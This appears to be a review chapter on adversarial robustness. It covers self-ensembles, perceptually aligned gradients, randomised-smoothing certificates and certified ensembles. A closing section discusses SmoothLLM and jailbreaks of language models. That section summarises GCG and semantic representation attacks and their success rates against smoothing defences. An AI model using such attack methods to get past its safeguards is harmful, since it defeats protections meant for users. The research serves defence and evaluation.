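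Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the classifier. At a lecture at EPFL in November 2024, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of possible classes. Most people chose the same wrong class as the classifier, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. If an attack makes a house look like a road to people too, the classifier is right to change its answer. Bartoldson and colleagues had made a similar point about CIFAR-10, where they estimated that attacks make the original label wrong in roughly 10% of cases. But two images shown with a limited choice of answers can't establish how often this happens in attacks on Fort's classifier, and a rate of 10% would explain only a small part of the fall from 48% to 14%.

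### A reproduction and a more cautious successor

*Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, a master's thesis at TU Wien and ETH Zurich (Jabary, 2025), tested the self-ensemble on CIFAR-10, mostly with the designers' code. One version was trained with random noise, shuffled resolutions and brief adversarial training, and another without any of these. Under projected gradient descent attacks, the second version's accuracy could fall almost to zero, while the first lost much less. Jabary had hoped for "zero-cost robustness", meaning robustness without adversarial training, and concluded that the design does not provide it.

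The test does not directly check the published claim, because the version without adversarial training also lacked the noise that is part of the original design. Jabary also found that attacks on the combined output were generally ineffective, even though attacks on individual layers could be very strong. Given Zhang and colleagues' findings, this is probably because CrossMax masked the gradients, so the good results with adversarial training and noise may also be too high.

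Researchers still propose ensembles that rely on random changes to the input, sometimes with narrower claims. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes SAFER, a defence for models that keep adjusting to new inputs after deployment. SAFER's protection held when the researchers replaced projected gradient descent with AutoAttack, but they made these attacks on a surrogate model and transferred them to SAFER. They also separately tested an attacker who knew about the defence, then limited their claim to transferred attacks and called fully adaptive attacks an open challenge.

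### Recognisable attacks as evidence

The pictures of apples and mountains had seemed like strong evidence because earlier research had linked such images to robustness. A network has perceptually aligned gradients if following its gradient towards a class adds features that people associate with that class. Tsipras and colleagues first observed such gradients in adversarially trained networks. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them under randomised smoothing, which suggested that robust classifiers generally have them.

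Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested whether training networks to have aligned gradients makes them robust. They did this without showing the networks any altered images, for example by rewarding gradients that pointed from the current image towards an image of the target class. These networks were considerably more robust than ordinary ones. Adding the same objective improved the robustness of adversarial training by up to 2.24 percentage points and that of TRADES by up to 5.25. Training for aligned gradients can therefore be useful, but this is an average tendency across the networks tested, so a new design that produces such gradients in another way isn't necessarily robust.

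A linear classifier can have perceptually aligned gradients without being robust. Its gradient is its list of weights, one per pixel, and these could form a perfect picture of an apple. A tiny change to an image could still fool the classifier if the image's score were close to the decision boundary, because robustness depends on the distance to the boundary and the picture shows only the gradient's direction. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, a 2023 paper, distinguishes several degrees of robustness, including a weak one, that affect alignment differently.

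The attack budgets also differed. Fort and Lakshminarayanan allowed changes of up to 128/255 when they turned pears into apples, 16 times the 8/255 budget in their robustness tests. Attacks on a classifier can produce a convincing apple with the larger budget even if faint, meaningless changes within 8/255 also fool it.

Another experiment in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's paper weakens the case further. They attacked seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers together, building the change to the image from layers at many resolutions and adding random noise and shifts during the search. This again produced recognisable pictures, although none of these classifiers had been made robust, so recognisable attacks can come from the attacker's search method. The self-ensemble has similar resolutions, noise and shifts built into its input, so even a simple attack on it searches in much the same way.

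## Ensembles with randomised smoothing

The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" classifier added random noise to its input, which mostly disrupted the attacks used to test it. Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but it takes a vote over thousands of noisy copies of the same image, and this vote yields a proof of robustness. The proof resembles the certificate for bagging, with random noise in the test input replacing random sampling of the training data. Combining randomised smoothing with an ensemble can extend the certificates to larger perturbations.

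### From a vote to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. The defender starts with any classifier and adds independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in the image. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the underlying classifier is most likely to output for such noisy copies. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No change to the image with an L2 size below

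$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and about 1.28 for 0.9.

A defender who knows only $p_A$ can assume the worst case, in which the runner-up gets all the remaining probability. The formula then takes its two-class form, $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28$, or about 0.64. If the defender could also show that the runner-up gets at most 0.05, the full formula would give a radius of about 0.73.

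The proof looks for the classifier that would suffer most from a given change $\delta$. Among all classifiers that give the top class a probability of $p_A$ around the original image, the worst has a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$. After the change, its probability for the top class is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the worst case, a change of size 0.4 lowers the top class's probability in the example from 0.9 to 0.68, and a change of size 0.64 lowers it to 0.5, so the class no longer has a majority. Because such a worst case exists, nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. The proof makes no assumptions about the underlying classifier, so it applies to networks of any size and to ensembles.

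Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They ran 100 noisy copies of the input through the network to guess the top class, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. The number of copies also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the radius is at most about $3.8\sigma$, which is 0.95 for $\sigma = 0.25$ and 1.9 for $\sigma = 0.5$.

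More noise allows larger certificates but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the best network for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Classifying an image without a certificate requires far fewer noisy copies, and an ImageNet prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

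### Averaging several networks

The certified radius depends on how consistently the network predicts the same class under noise, and averaging several networks makes the predictions more consistent. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) feeds each noisy copy of the input to $k$ networks, averages their logits and counts the class with the highest average as that copy's vote. It treats the combined networks as one classifier, so the guarantee applies without changes.

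Their argument concerns the margin, the gap between the top class's logit and another class's. Noise makes the margin fluctuate, and the network misclassifies a noisy copy when a margin falls below zero. If the fluctuations of any two networks have a correlation of $\zeta$, averaging multiplies the variance of the margin by

$$\frac{1 + \zeta(k-1)}{k}$$

This is the reciprocal of the expression under the square root in the earlier linear example, with $\zeta$ in place of the similarity between weight vectors. As before, the benefit levels off unless the correlation is zero.

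Suppose the margin follows a normal distribution, there are two classes, and one network gives the top class a probability of 0.9. Averaging ten networks with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance to 55% of that of a single network. The probability rises to 0.96, and with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 the certified radius grows from 0.64 to 0.86. Adding more networks with the same correlation could not raise the radius above 0.91. If the average margin is negative, however, averaging makes the ensemble choose the wrong class more often.

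The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5. Consistency training penalises predictions that vary under noise, and SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier.

| Training | Networks | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 1 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
| Noise only | 10 | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% |
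| Consistency | 1 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| Consistency | 10 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 52.6% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 52.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% | 30.4% |

The ensemble helped most where training had done least to stabilise the network. In the table, it added up to 7.8 points with noise-only training and at most 2.4 with SmoothAdv. The largest improvement that Horváth and colleagues report, 45%, is a relative increase in certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75, from 6.6% to 9.6%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three networks with consistency training raised certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 from 24.4% to 28.6%. Each test used 500 images, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

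The networks in these ensembles had the same architecture and training method and differed only in their random seeds. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that such networks share many weaknesses. The ensembles can still work here because the averaging only has to cancel the networks' different reactions to random noise, while the certificate provides the protection against attacks.

Ten networks need ten times as much computation per noisy copy as one. Using that extra computation to run a single network on more copies helped little, except at radii too large to certify with fewer copies. Most of the benefit of ensembles came from the first three to five networks. With noise-only training, three small networks did better than one large network with about twice their combined parameters.

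Horváth and colleagues also found two ways to save computation. If the defender fixes the radius in advance, the procedure can start with 100 copies and continue to 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 only if the result is still unclear. If the first five networks in a ten-network ensemble agree on a copy, the other five need not run. Together, these methods made certifying the ensemble up to 67 times faster, so it could take less time than certifying one network by the standard method. The first method also works for single networks, making certification up to about 34 times faster.

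### Diverse gradients and large margins

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, asked which properties of the members make an ensemble certifiably robust. Let $m_j(x)$ be the amount by which member $j$'s probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for some wrong class. They proved that an average of $K$ members withstands every change smaller than $r$ if, for each wrong class,

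$$\left\|\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \nabla m_j(x)\right\|_2 \le \frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_j m_j(x) - \beta r$$

where $\beta$ limits how quickly the members' gradients can change. The left side is small when the gradients are short or point in different directions, and the right side is large when the members are confident and correct. A necessary condition has the same form, with $+\beta r$ in place of $-\beta r$.

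The two conditions coincide only for linear models, where $\beta$ is zero. For other models, the gap between them grows with the radius. Smoothing with noise guarantees a $\beta$ of at most $2/\sigma^2$. A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so with $\beta$ at that bound, the sufficient condition can't hold for a radius above about $0.71\sigma$. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem becomes coarse at large radii. They compute their certificates with the method of Cohen and colleagues, and the theorem is mainly useful for choosing a training objective.

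Diversity-Regularized Training (DRT) adds two penalties for each pair of members that both classify a noisy image correctly. One penalises small margins. The other is the length of the sum of the two members' margin gradients, which is small if the gradients are short or opposed. Unlike GAL, DRT therefore takes into account the gradients' length as well as their direction.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the best of three noise levels for each radius. Each ensemble has three members.

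| Classifier | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, single | 78.9% | 47.4% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| Noise only, averaged | 80.8% | 53.6% | 29.2% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Noise only, averaged, DRT | 81.5% | 57.9% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 16.4% |
| SmoothAdv, single | 68.9% | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| SmoothAdv, averaged | 71.8% | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
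| SmoothAdv, averaged, DRT | 72.6% | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |

Yang and colleagues' results for plain averaging are similar to Horváth and colleagues', although their descriptions seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues call the gains marginal and usually below 2%, but with noise-only training, averaging added about 6 points at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, much as it did in Horváth and colleagues' experiment. In both experiments, averaging added little when the members had SmoothAdv training.

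DRT's clearest gains were at large radii, where its certified accuracy was 4 to 9 points higher than that of plain averaging. With noise-only members, it trained about twice as fast as SmoothAdv because it needs no adversarial examples. Its certified accuracy at large radii was also 6 to 10 points higher than that of ADP and GAL adapted for smoothing. The gains were smaller on ImageNet. With SmoothAdv members, DRT raised certified accuracy at a radius of 3.0 from 22.0% to 23.2%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 55.2% to 49.8%, below that of a single network.

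Other ways of combining certified models can invalidate the proof. A cascading ensemble tries its members in order and returns the first prediction that comes with a certificate. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal et al., 2022) shows that the ensemble's certificates are unsound. A small change to the input can stop the first member from certifying its answer, so that the ensemble returns a different answer from a later member. Averaging the members first and then smoothing the result avoids this, because the proof then covers the ensemble's final output.

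### CEAR

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, brought distillation back into this design. Their ensemble has five students:

1. Train teachers on unaltered images and soften their outputs at temperatures of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.
2. Train one student on the soft labels from each temperature, with noise added to the student's images. The noise level varies at random between half and one and a half times a chosen value.
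3. At test time, add noise to the input, combine the students' probabilities and vote over many noisy copies.

The temperatures are far below the 100 that defensive distillation used, because very flat soft labels would give the students little information. Sadig and colleagues mixed temperatures and noise levels to make the students differ. They also wanted the noise and the temperatures to obscure the gradients, although they cite the finding that hidden gradients can create a false sense of security.

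The paper tests two new combining rules. The robust weighted rule averages the students' probabilities, weighting each student in proportion to its certified accuracy on validation images. The geometric median rule chooses the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the students' outputs, so one wildly wrong student has little influence. However, when discussing computing requirements, the paper describes this second rule as averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. That gives a geometric mean, which a single student can drag down by assigning a class a probability near zero, so it is unclear which rule the experiments used.

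The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, again with the best noise level for each radius. SWEEN is an earlier smoothed ensemble with weighted members. The last row shows the better result from the two rules, with or without varied noise.

| Classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 38% | 15% | 6% | 1% |
| SWEEN | 46% | 20% | 9% | 4% |
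| CEAR | 51% | 25% | 15% | 8% |

CEAR beats both baselines here, but they are weak. Yang and colleagues measured 23.1% at a radius of 1.0 for a single network of the same architecture, also trained only on noise. Their plain average of three such networks did slightly better than CEAR at every radius in the table, and DRT did much better. Sadig and colleagues did not compare CEAR with DRT, SmoothAdv or consistency training.

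Their appendix also includes a plain majority vote among the same students. On CIFAR-10 with varied noise, the weighted rule ranged from 3 points worse than the majority vote to 5 points better. The geometric median usually did best at small radii when all the students had the same noise level, while the weighted rule with varied noise did best at larger radii. They left the effect of temperature to future work, so the results don't show whether distillation helped.

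At least one of the published figures for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, must be wrong. The single network's certified accuracy rises from 7% at a radius of 0.4 to 9% at 0.5, but it cannot rise with the radius, because a certificate for the larger radius also covers the smaller one.

The evidence that the students are diverse comes from a transfer test. Sadig and colleagues attacked one student at a time with three gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack and measured how often the resulting adversarial examples fooled the ensemble. With an L-infinity budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded 46.0% of the time against CEAR and 60.1% against SWEEN. Attacks on a single smoothed network succeeded 96.6% of the time, but they targeted that network directly.

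This test was not adaptive, because the attacks did not target the combined output. It also left out AutoAttack's gradient-free attack, which could have revealed gradient masking. These limitations affect CEAR's claim of low transferability, which depends on this test, but not its certificates.

### What the guarantee leaves out

These certificates use L2 distance, while most of the attacks in earlier sections had an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that much gives an L2 distance of 1.74, so a certificate needs at least that radius to rule out every such attack. At a radius of 1.75, the best certified accuracy in the experiments above was about 25%. For a standard ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the required radius is about 12, four times the largest radius Cohen and colleagues reported for that dataset.

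The guarantee is also statistical. A confidence level of 99.9% allows a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong, so ten false certificates among 10,000 certified images would be unsurprising. An attacker can also exploit abstention. A change slightly smaller than the radius can't make another class win, but it can bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier often abstains. In a system that has to act on every image, abstaining may be as harmful as an error.

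Smoothed ensembles are less accurate than undefended networks and need more computation. Undefended networks can classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the smoothed ensembles classified about 80% correctly with light noise and between 50% and 70% with noise of 0.5. A ten-network ensemble that votes over 100 noisy copies needs up to 1,000 network runs for each prediction, and up to a million for a certificate based on 100,000 copies.

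### Altered copies of a prompt

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, applied randomised smoothing to jailbreaks, prompts written to make a language model comply with harmful requests. SmoothLLM randomly changes a few per cent of the characters in each of up to about 20 copies of a prompt, runs the model on each copy and returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. On one model, it reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends odd characters to a prompt, from 98% to below 1%. On another model, changing 5% of the characters lowered accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 76.7% to 70.3%. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once enough characters change, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the success rate declines gradually and does not reach zero. Their weaker, probabilistic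 certificate also assumes an attacker who does not adapt. Robey and colleagues' adaptive attack did no better than the ordinary one, but they had optimised it against a differentiable stand-in for SmoothLLM and relied on it transferring to the real defence. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later attack, apparently not tailored to SmoothLLM, that targets meaning instead of exact wording. It succeeded 96% to 100% of the time against SmoothLLM and 92% of the time without it. One proposed explanation is that garbled prompts look unlike the text used in safety training. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, therefore repair each altered copy before the model answers, for instance by correcting its spelling or paraphrasing it. They report that this version withstands adaptive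 attacks, though the evidence so far is their own.
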